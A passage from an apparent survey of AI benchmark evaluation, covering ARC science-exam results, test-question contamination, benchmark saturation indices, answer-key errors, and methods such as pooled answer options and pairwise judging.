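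Aristo's results on counting questions support Davis. A typical question says that Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and got the milk, and asks how many objects he is holding. Few people would get this wrong. Aristo scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because it often chose "three", which was rarely correct. Its training questions contained nothing similar. Clark and colleagues report that Aristo could do all of these tests almost perfectly once it had trained on them. So the network could learn to count small numbers of objects, but it could pass science exams without doing so.

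### Removing the answer options

Multiple choice also makes an exam easier for a machine, which only has to rank four options and can do so on weak evidence. To test how much this mattered, Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues at AI2 turned ARC's questions into ARC-DA, a test in which a system has to write the answer itself (*Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, 2021).

Many exam questions make no sense without their options. The group first dropped questions containing phrases such as "which of", "most" or "best", which removed about half. Five crowdworkers then answered each remaining question, and a question stayed only if at least two of them gave answers that shared a significant word. Finally, AI2 staff dropped questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect", corrected the answers and reworded some questions. This left 2,985 of the 7,787 questions,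 with 8,436 acceptable answers. One ARC question is about what many animals depend on plants for, and its options are shelter, pollination, seed dispersal and sunlight. In ARC-DA, both "food" and "shelter" are correct.

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 11 billion parameters that was already trained on several question sets. Its best version scored 81 out of 100 when crowdworkers rated its answers, and an F1 of 61.4. The F1 is much lower because the lists of accepted answers are incomplete. F1 can also be too generous, since "from solid to liquid" gets full marks when the answer is "from liquid to solid". The crowdworkers' ratings were also imperfect, and the group thought perfect answers would have scored only about 90.

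One of the researchers also graded the answers to 338 development questions:

| | Without retrieved sentences | With retrieved sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version | 86.8% | 92.6% |
| Written answers, graded by a researcher | 78.7% | 85.9% |

The network scored 7 or 8 points lower when it had to write its answers instead of choosing them, although its chance of a lucky guess fell from 25% to almost nothing. Its multiple-choice score therefore did not depend mainly on the options. But the comparison favors the network, because the filtering had removed the questions that depend most on the options, those that ask for the best or most likely one.

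Training on both formats also helped with the original test. The same network scored 81.4% on ARC's Challenge Set and 92.7% on the Easy Set, both records at the time.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

All these systems trained on exam questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it without that training. GPT-3 received each question either alone or after one or more solved examples. On ARC's Challenge Set it scored 51.4% with no examples, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with several. These scores are about twice what guessing would get, but the best fine-tuned system at the time scored 78.5%.

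Within three years, a model tested in the same way had overtaken every fine-tuned system. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 96.3% after 25 examples, or about 43 mistakes on 1,172 questions.

| Year | System | Fine-tuned for this kind of test? | ARC Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DGEM, the best system at ARC's release | Yes | 27.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, several examples | No | 51.5% |
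| 2020 | Best fine-tuned system | Yes | 78.5% |
| 2021 | AI2's network trained on both formats | Yes | 81.4% |
| 2022 | PaLM, from Google, 8 examples | No | 85.2% |
| 2022 | ST-MoE, from Google | Yes | 86.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, 25 examples | No | 85.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, 25 examples | No | 96.3% |

The models may have passed because they had absorbed the relevant facts in training, because they could write out their reasoning before answering, or because they had already seen the questions.

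### Facts absorbed in training

Aristo's most common problem was that its search found nothing useful. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not search on ARC, so whatever knowledge they used must have come from training. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on these benchmarks before training it with human feedback, which suggests its scores came from the text it learned from rather than from later training in how to answer.

AI2's 11-billion-parameter network lies between the two approaches. It scored 86.8% on the multiple-choice questions without retrieved sentences, so by 2021 a network could answer most of them from what it had learned. Adding retrieved sentences raised its score by 6 points.

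More direct evidence comes from a much smaller model. *Arkios* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters, trained on English and Nepali. Most of the English text came from educational web pages. The model scored 41.6% on the Challenge Set. Three open models of similar size had published scores of 26 to 31%, although two of them were trained on 20 times as much text. Regmi and colleagues attribute part of the lead to the match between their training text and school science, but the models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot show how much the match contributed.

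GPT-4's result on DROP, the reading test that involves arithmetic, also fits this explanation. DROP supplies the facts in a passage, so stored knowledge is less useful. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 80.9, below the best fine-tuned system's 88.4. DROP was the only one of the seven benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison on which GPT-4 did not lead.

Some ARC questions require inference as well as facts. Somebody who knows about gravity, for example, still has to work out what happens to a rocket's weight. But a model that has read thousands of pages about weight in space may have little left to work out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that most benchmarks allow this. ARC scores don't show whether a model recalled an answer or inferred it, because the scoring program checks only which option the model picked.

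### Written-out reasoning

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ran 16 mostly small models on the Challenge Set, first asking for the answer alone and then asking for reasoning first. They repeated the second test with the questions machine-translated into Italian. These are seven of the models:

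| Model | Answer alone | With reasoning | With reasoning, in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 88.1% | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 90.5% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 95.1% | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 90.0% | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 81.7% | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| LLaMAntino 3 8B (Italian version of a Llama model) | 45.7% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
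| Minerva 7B (Italian) | 26.2% | 25.4% | 26.1% |

Reasoning added 7 points for gpt-oss-20b and 5 for Qwen3-8B. It made no clear difference to GPT-5 nano or Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores changed by about one point, roughly the margin of error. The gains may be overstated, because the scoring program accepted only an exact answer in the test without reasoning but looked for the answer anywhere in the text in the test with it. LLaMAntino's 30-point gain is probably due in large part to this difference, since the related Llama model scored 81.7% without reasoning.

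GPT-4 had reached 96.3% by picking a letter, without writing out its reasoning. In OpenAI's comparison, it wrote out its reasoning only on a set of mathematics problems. Written-out reasoning can therefore explain the last few points some small models gained, but not the rise from 51% to 96%.

### Leaked test questions

ARC's questions come from public exams, and AI2 put the whole set online. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, checked how many were in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that supplies a large part of most models' training text. They searched Bing for each question together with its right answer, then checked whether Common Crawl listed the pages that matched closely.

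Common Crawl contained 336 of the 1,172 Challenge test questions (28.7%), and for 283 of them (24.1%) the page also contained the answer. The share of leaked questions in exam-based tests had risen sharply since 2020 as people copied and discussed the questions. Questions that crowdworkers wrote from scratch leaked much less. For example, only 1.1% of Winogrande's questions were in Common Crawl.

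Leaked questions do not always raise a model's score. Li and colleagues compared 15 models from 2023 on leaked and clean ARC questions, and 11 did better on those that had leaked with their answers. The average gain works out to about 5 points. Llama 2 70B, one of the largest models, gained 11 points, from 45.6% to 56.7%. However, the groups of leaked questions appear to have been small. Most models' percentages are possible with a group of 52 questions but not with 283, so a 10-point difference for a single model could easily be chance.

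Even the larger gain would matter little overall, because scoring 11 points higher on a quarter of the test raises the total by less than 3 points.

The same figures limit how much leaks could have helped GPT-4. If it had memorized all 283 questions that were online with their answers, its 43 mistakes would all be among the other 889, and it would still have scored 95.2% on those. This limit is not firm, because a search of Common Crawl misses leaks from other sources, such as private collections. OpenAI checked its training data for test questions and found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had been included by accident.

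The Italian results also suggest that the models weren't reciting answers to English questions. The three best models in the table lost only 1 to 3 points on the translated questions, and they should have lost many more if they were reciting. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a model may be able to connect a translated question with an answer it learned in English. The models that lost more may be worse at Italian.

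The equivalent figures for SQuAD are probably less alarming than they look. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of SQuAD 2.0's questions as contaminated. They flagged an example if it shared a run of 13 words with the training text. As with BERT, in most of these cases GPT-3 had probably seen the Wikipedia paragraph but not the question about it.

Of the three explanations, the best supported is that the models absorbed facts during training. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the small educational model all answered questions without being given any facts. Leaked test questions probably added a few points to some scores, and reasoning helped some of the smaller models.

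### ARC as a test for small models

ARC is still widely used, but mostly for models that are small or cheap to train. Sassella and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular reasoning test by downloads. The scores they report range from 25% to 95%, so ARC separates models of this size well. Regmi and colleagues used it to evaluate a model whose main training run cost about $2,500.

Scores for small models depend heavily on how the test is run. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 40.4% on 500 Challenge questions without examples, and 50.8% with examples and written-out reasoning. Sassella and colleagues measured 90.5% and 95.1% for the same model. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, scored 27.4% without examples, about the same as guessing, while Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 92.2%. The 50-point gap between the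 two studies' results for Qwen3-8B cannot reflect its knowledge of science. The most likely causes are a limit on how much the model could write, or a scoring program that failed to find the answer in its text.

Regmi and colleagues documented a similar problem on a reading test. When their model had to answer with a letter, it scored 23.6% in English, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. When they instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, it scored 38.7%. The model could answer some of the questions but could not reliably give its answers as letters. For models this small, a score near 25% may only mean that the model did not follow the answer format.

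### The harder science tests

Developers of stronger models have moved on to other exams. Sassella and colleagues list the tests four groups of developers used when they introduced their models. The reports on DeepSeekMoE and Llama 3, both from 2024, include ARC's Challenge Set. Those on Qwen3 and gpt-oss, both from 2025, omit it and include GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The gpt-oss report also includes the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam.

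These tests require knowledge that few people have, and the questions often take several steps to answer. Models therefore have more room to improve on them than on an exam for 13-year-olds. But the answer keys are harder to check. Reviewers had to correct much of Humanity's Last Exam in 2026, so a model can lose points on it for a correct answer.

Harder exams do not resolve Davis's objection either, because experts writing questions for other experts have even less reason than schoolteachers to ask how many objects Daniel is holding.

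## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

People call a benchmark saturated when its top scores bunch together near the maximum, when models pass the human score, or when the only questions models still miss have wrong reference answers. These events often happen years apart, and one can happen without the others.

### SQuAD after the human score

For at least 16 months after a system first passed the human exact-match score in January 2018, SQuAD 1.1 could still show which systems were better. That first system beat the crowdworkers by only 33 questions, but ANNA, the top system in July 2021, beat them by about 790. Most of that gain had come by May 2019, with XLNet, and Miller and colleagues confirmed with new Wikipedia questions that it was real.

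SQuAD then lost most of its power to tell models apart. More than two years after XLNet, ANNA's exact-match score was only 0.72 points higher, a difference of 69 questions. If two equally good systems each answered a separate random sample of 9,533 questions, their scores could easily differ by 0.8 points by chance. ANNA and XLNet answered the same questions, which reduces the margin of error, so ANNA may well be the better system, but the gap was barely large enough to detect.

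Faulty and ambiguous questions set a separate limit on scores. Systems had probably almost reached it by 2021, when ANNA's F1 was slightly higher than that of the practiced readers tested by Miller and colleagues. The human score that systems passed in 2018 did not show where that limit was.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without human scores. Those scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and models that pass them can still differ from one another. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a new type of model might still score higher.

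Their index compares the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5. They chose five because most benchmarks have results for about five to seven recent, capable models. For a test with n questions and scores written as fractions, the calculation is:

1. Reduce the number of questions to an "effective" size, n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of n.
2. Estimate how much chance affects each score: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n_eff). This is the standard error.
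3. Combine the two errors to get the standard error of the difference: SE_diff = √(SE(s1)² + SE(s5)²).
4. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s1 − s5) ÷ SE_diff.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low. A benchmark counts as saturated at 0.7 or above, where the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

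Suppose the best model scores 97% on ARC's 1,172 Challenge test questions and the fifth best scores 95%. (These scores are only illustrative.)

- n_eff = √1,172 = 34.2
- SE_diff = √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 34.2) = 0.047
- R = 0.02 ÷ 0.047 = 0.42
- index = exp(−0.42²) = 0.84

So ARC would be highly saturated.

The index covers only half of the definition, because it measures how close the scores are to each other and not how close they are to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but readers can't tell from the index alone whether scores have stalled below the ceiling or reached it.

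### How much the result depends on test size

Step 1 has a large effect on the result. If the ARC calculation uses all 1,172 questions instead of 34.2, SE_diff falls to 0.008, R rises to 2.47, and the index falls to 0.002. With the same two scores, ARC then counts as not saturated at all instead of highly saturated.

The table repeats this comparison for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues analyze. The last column shows the result of their formula using the full number of questions.

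| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with n^0.5 | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| ARC Challenge Set (illustrative scores) | 1,172 | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
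| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

With the full number of questions, only LiveBench still counts as saturated, and only just.

The full number of questions is the right sample size for testing whether a gap could be due to the chance selection of questions. By that standard, a two-point lead on ARC is probably real. Using the square root of that number instead makes the test seem much smaller than it is. With the best model at 97%, the fifth would then have to score as low as about 83% for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level.

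Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number of questions, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated. When they compared the two versions, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. They say that most of the others moved to a neighboring one.

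The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. A wider margin than the one calculated from the full number of questions may be justified, because leaderboard scores also depend on how each group runs the test, as the 50-point disagreement over Qwen3-8B's ARC score showed. But a longer test doesn't reduce this kind of error, so the square root of the number of questions doesn't measure it.

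### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and recent results, then added others to cover more languages and formats. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

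The list includes several of the reading tests discussed above: SQuAD 2.0, DROP, RACE, Natural Questions and TyDi QA. It also includes QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the science test OpenBookQA. ARC's science questions are not on it, although the unrelated ARC-AGI is. None of the five benchmarks the group examines in detail is a reading test.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The count of 29 depends on the square-root rule, though, and would probably be much lower with the full number of questions.

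Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects in a regression that included many properties. More heavily cited benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, but not significantly so after controlling for age.

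Larger tests had a lower index, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger. This is sensible because more questions make small differences easier to detect. But the index's formula includes the number of questions, so some of the relationship between test size and the index is arithmetic.

Private test sets did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to settle the matter. It would not be surprising if the result held up, because keeping the questions secret only stops models from memorizing them, and scores also bunch together when models become good at the task. Stanford hid SQuAD's test set from the start, and the top systems on it still ended up within a point of one another.

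The group found no clear difference between multiple-choice and free-form tests. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. Tests written by experts did somewhat better than others of similar age.

Saturation can also be a good sign. Scores should bunch near the top if a test measures a skill well and every leading model has mastered it. The questions the models still get wrong help show whether they have mastered the skill.

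### The ceiling set by the answer key

When the best models score 95% on a test, researchers often assume that the remaining 5% are mistakes in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this for 15 older benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. They gave several leading models a sample of questions from each benchmark and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed faulty questions.

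| | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Removed as faulty | 86 | 66 | 41 |
| Reference answer corrected | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Questions kept | 164 | 184 | 209 |
| Share of model errors due to the benchmark | 82% | 91% | 77% |

The models averaged 56.2 errors on the 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions, a score of about 78%. After the cleaning, they averaged 9.9 errors on the remaining 164, a score of about 94%.

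Most of the faulty reading questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. Others made little sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. Few of the faults were plain errors in the answer key, so the 86 removals are not comparable with the 7 wrong labels that Rajpurkar and colleagues found among 100 unanswerable questions.

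The cleaning also favors the models to some extent. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so removing any of them can only lower the total number of errors. But they would have missed a bad question if every model gave its reference answer.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) confirms that some of SQuAD 2.0's supposedly unanswerable questions have answers. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* examined 100 cases, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions, in which a program that judges whether a text answers a question disagreed with the dataset's label. The label appeared to be wrong in 26 of them.

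The problem also affects tests of other skills. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, describes how the developers checked every question that one of their strongest comparison models got wrong in 15 Arabic benchmark sets. They removed 5.3% of all the questions, and 18.2% of those in one medical set.

Wrong labels lower every model's score, but they don't necessarily change the ranking. Suppose 5% of the answers in a four-option test's answer key are wrong, and two models really answer 99% and 97% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes are spread evenly, they will score about 94.1% and 92.2%. The better model still leads by 1.9 points. It makes only a third as many real mistakes as the other, but this is hard to see from the scores, because 5.9% of its answers are marked wrong compared with 7.8% of the other's.

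Wrong labels change the ranking of models if some models agree with them more often than others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) studied tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. After the researchers corrected a sample of questions and answers, the systems' new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one.

The checks also found real mistakes by the models. On the cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions, the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested still made between 3 and 35 errors each, so the remaining questions could separate models well. A DROP question asked which of two events happened second, the Russians blocking Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Several models named the blockade, which came first. When the group generated more questions of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got over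 85% of them wrong. A researcher who had dismissed the last few errors as bad labels would have missed this weakness. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

Checking every question by hand is expensive. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to decide which questions people should check first. It extends item response theory with a fourth parameter that limits how often the most able models get a question right. If a low limit fits the results much better, the answer key may be wrong. The method found errors better than the alternatives the researchers tried, and it improves as more models take the test.

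### Pooling the answer options

Other researchers have tried to make a saturated test harder without writing new questions. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model can often get the right answer by ruling out the other three. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes elimination harder by combining the options of several questions about the same passage. A model answering four RACE questions sees all 16 options in one list and assigns one to each question, using each option at most once.

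This nearly eliminates lucky guesses. With N questions and M options in the list, the chance of guessing the whole group correctly is:

(M − N)! ÷ M!

The chance of guessing all four answers correctly from a shared pool of 16 options, using each option at most once, is 1 ÷ (16 × 15 × 14 × 13), or 1 in 43,680. With four separate four-option questions, it would be 1 in 256.

The group tried this on eight benchmarks with 18 models, all of which did worse than on the ordinary questions. The table gives some of the results for RACE:

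| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 68.9% |

The best two models were half a point apart on ordinary multiple choice and 6.6 points apart with pooled options. For the 11 models tested on RACE, the index of Akhtar and colleagues is 0.68 in the ordinary format and 0.13 in the pooled one. Only some of these models were among the leaders in 2026, so the comparison shows how pooling affects scores but not whether RACE is saturated for the best models.

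Eltahir and colleagues tested whether the models lost points simply because the list of options was longer. They kept the longer list but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. On QuALITY, every model then scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. So the models lost points because the pooled options were plausible, not because the list was long.

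Pooling can create new errors in the answer key because an option written for one question may also be a correct answer to another. Three models checked QuALITY for such cases, and at least two agreed on a possible second answer for 7.5% of the questions. These questions appeared in 83 of the 300 groups. Excluding those groups raised the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly from 52.0% to 56.2%. The drop in scores with pooling is therefore partly due to faulty questions, though most of it seems to be real.

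The same questions can test whether models abstain when the correct answer is missing from the list. The researchers removed two of the five correct answers in each QuALITY group and told the models they could answer "none". Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 75.0% and 75.3% on the questions that still had answers. But Gemini 3.6 Flash picked an answer for 27.8% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, while Flash-Lite did so for 69.8%. Seven of the eight open models picked an answer for at least 87% of these questions.

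These rates depend heavily on the format. When the models got ordinary multiple-choice questions with "none of these" as an option, all 11 gave fewer wrong answers to questions without a correct option, but ten of them also declined more questions that did have one. SQuAD 2.0 needed crowdworkers to write its unanswerable questions, while deleting an answer requires no new questions. Neither method gives an abstention rate that holds in every setting.

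Pooling also keeps some of the original test's weaknesses. When the researchers removed the passages from RACE, at least two of three models still got the right answer on 64.4% of the questions, compared with about 16% expected from guessing. The researchers removed such questions from QuALITY but kept them in RACE, which would otherwise have had too few left. Pooling requires related multiple-choice questions. SQuAD has several questions on each paragraph but no answer options. ARC has options but no passages, so its questions would need to be grouped by topic, as the researchers did for GPQA.

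### Judging how models solved the easy questions

Two models can both answer a question correctly but not equally well. One might explain a science answer clearly while the other guesses after a muddled argument. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict how well models will do on harder questions. The group behind the paper includes LASR Labs (an AI safety research program) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

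The group imitated saturation using older models and tests in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The science questions were 200 from ARC's Challenge Set, 198 from GPQA and 210 from Humanity's Last Exam that reviewers had confirmed. For each half-year, the method worked as follows:

1. Take the models from the previous half-year, whose abilities are known, and find the three best.
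2. Put every question that all three answered correctly in the easy set, and the rest in the hard set.
3. Use the hard set to measure the ability of each new model, and hide the result.
4. Collect the new models' written answers to easy questions, keeping only the correct ones.
5. Show another language model two correct answers to the same question and ask which came from the more capable model. Repeat this for many pairs, including pairs of older models.
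6. Use the older models' known abilities to turn these judgments into a predicted ability for each new model.

This approach, called pairwise judging, had an average squared error of 0.26 across 16 new models, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the scores on the easy questions. A typical prediction was off by about 0.5 instead of 1.2, on a scale where the science abilities of the late-2025 models ranged from 0.10 to 1.55. Neither measuring the length and style of the answers nor having a model grade each answer separately did nearly as well.

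The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if there had been no progress. A forecast that continued the trend would probably have done better, and the figure of 5.3 doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain over that forecast.

The results for each subject are also less impressive than the average:

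| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Statistically significant improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |

The researchers also repeated the experiment for earlier half-years in science and mathematics, going back to 2024. In four of the ten cases, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline. It did worst in mathematics in early 2025, when the first open models trained to reason at length appeared. The judges rated these models 2 to 3 units below their real ability. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges reduced the error by about half.

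This is a serious weakness, because people most need a good estimate when a new type of model arrives. The written reasoning also matters in ordinary periods. Without it, the science error rose from 0.27 to 0.94 in a smaller test. Companies often hide the full reasoning of their best models. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models the group tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on programming.

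The method cannot replace harder tests altogether, because step 6 relies on older models whose abilities the researchers measured on harder questions. It could still give an early estimate of a new model's ability while researchers write a harder test.

### Writing harder tests

The usual response to saturation is a new test, but new tests have been saturating faster and faster. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares how long it took for a model to reach 80% on several of them. It took about 31 months on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge released in 2020, about 15 months on GPQA's hardest questions, and about three months on a Korean professional exam from May 2025.

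A common way to make a test hard is to keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as AI2 did for ARC and the DROP researchers did with BiDAF. This also keeps questions whose listed answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model gets 90% of the others right. It will miss 97 of the sound questions and probably all 30 of the faulty ones. The share of faulty questions would then rise from 3% to nearly a quarter.

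*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image tests. On a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that earlier models had misidentified, the best model scored 42.5%. Its score rose to 53.0% when the researchers also accepted the answers two judges had agreed on for the images the judges considered mislabeled. About a third of the five best models' errors were on those images.

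KAIO, the Korean mathematics test that Son and colleagues built, was too small to reliably separate the two best models in 2025, even though it was far from saturated. They gathered 331 contest problems, checked them for ambiguity and leaks, and kept the 44 that earlier strong models consistently failed. GPT-5 scored 62.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.3%, but with only 44 problems, two models at this level have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
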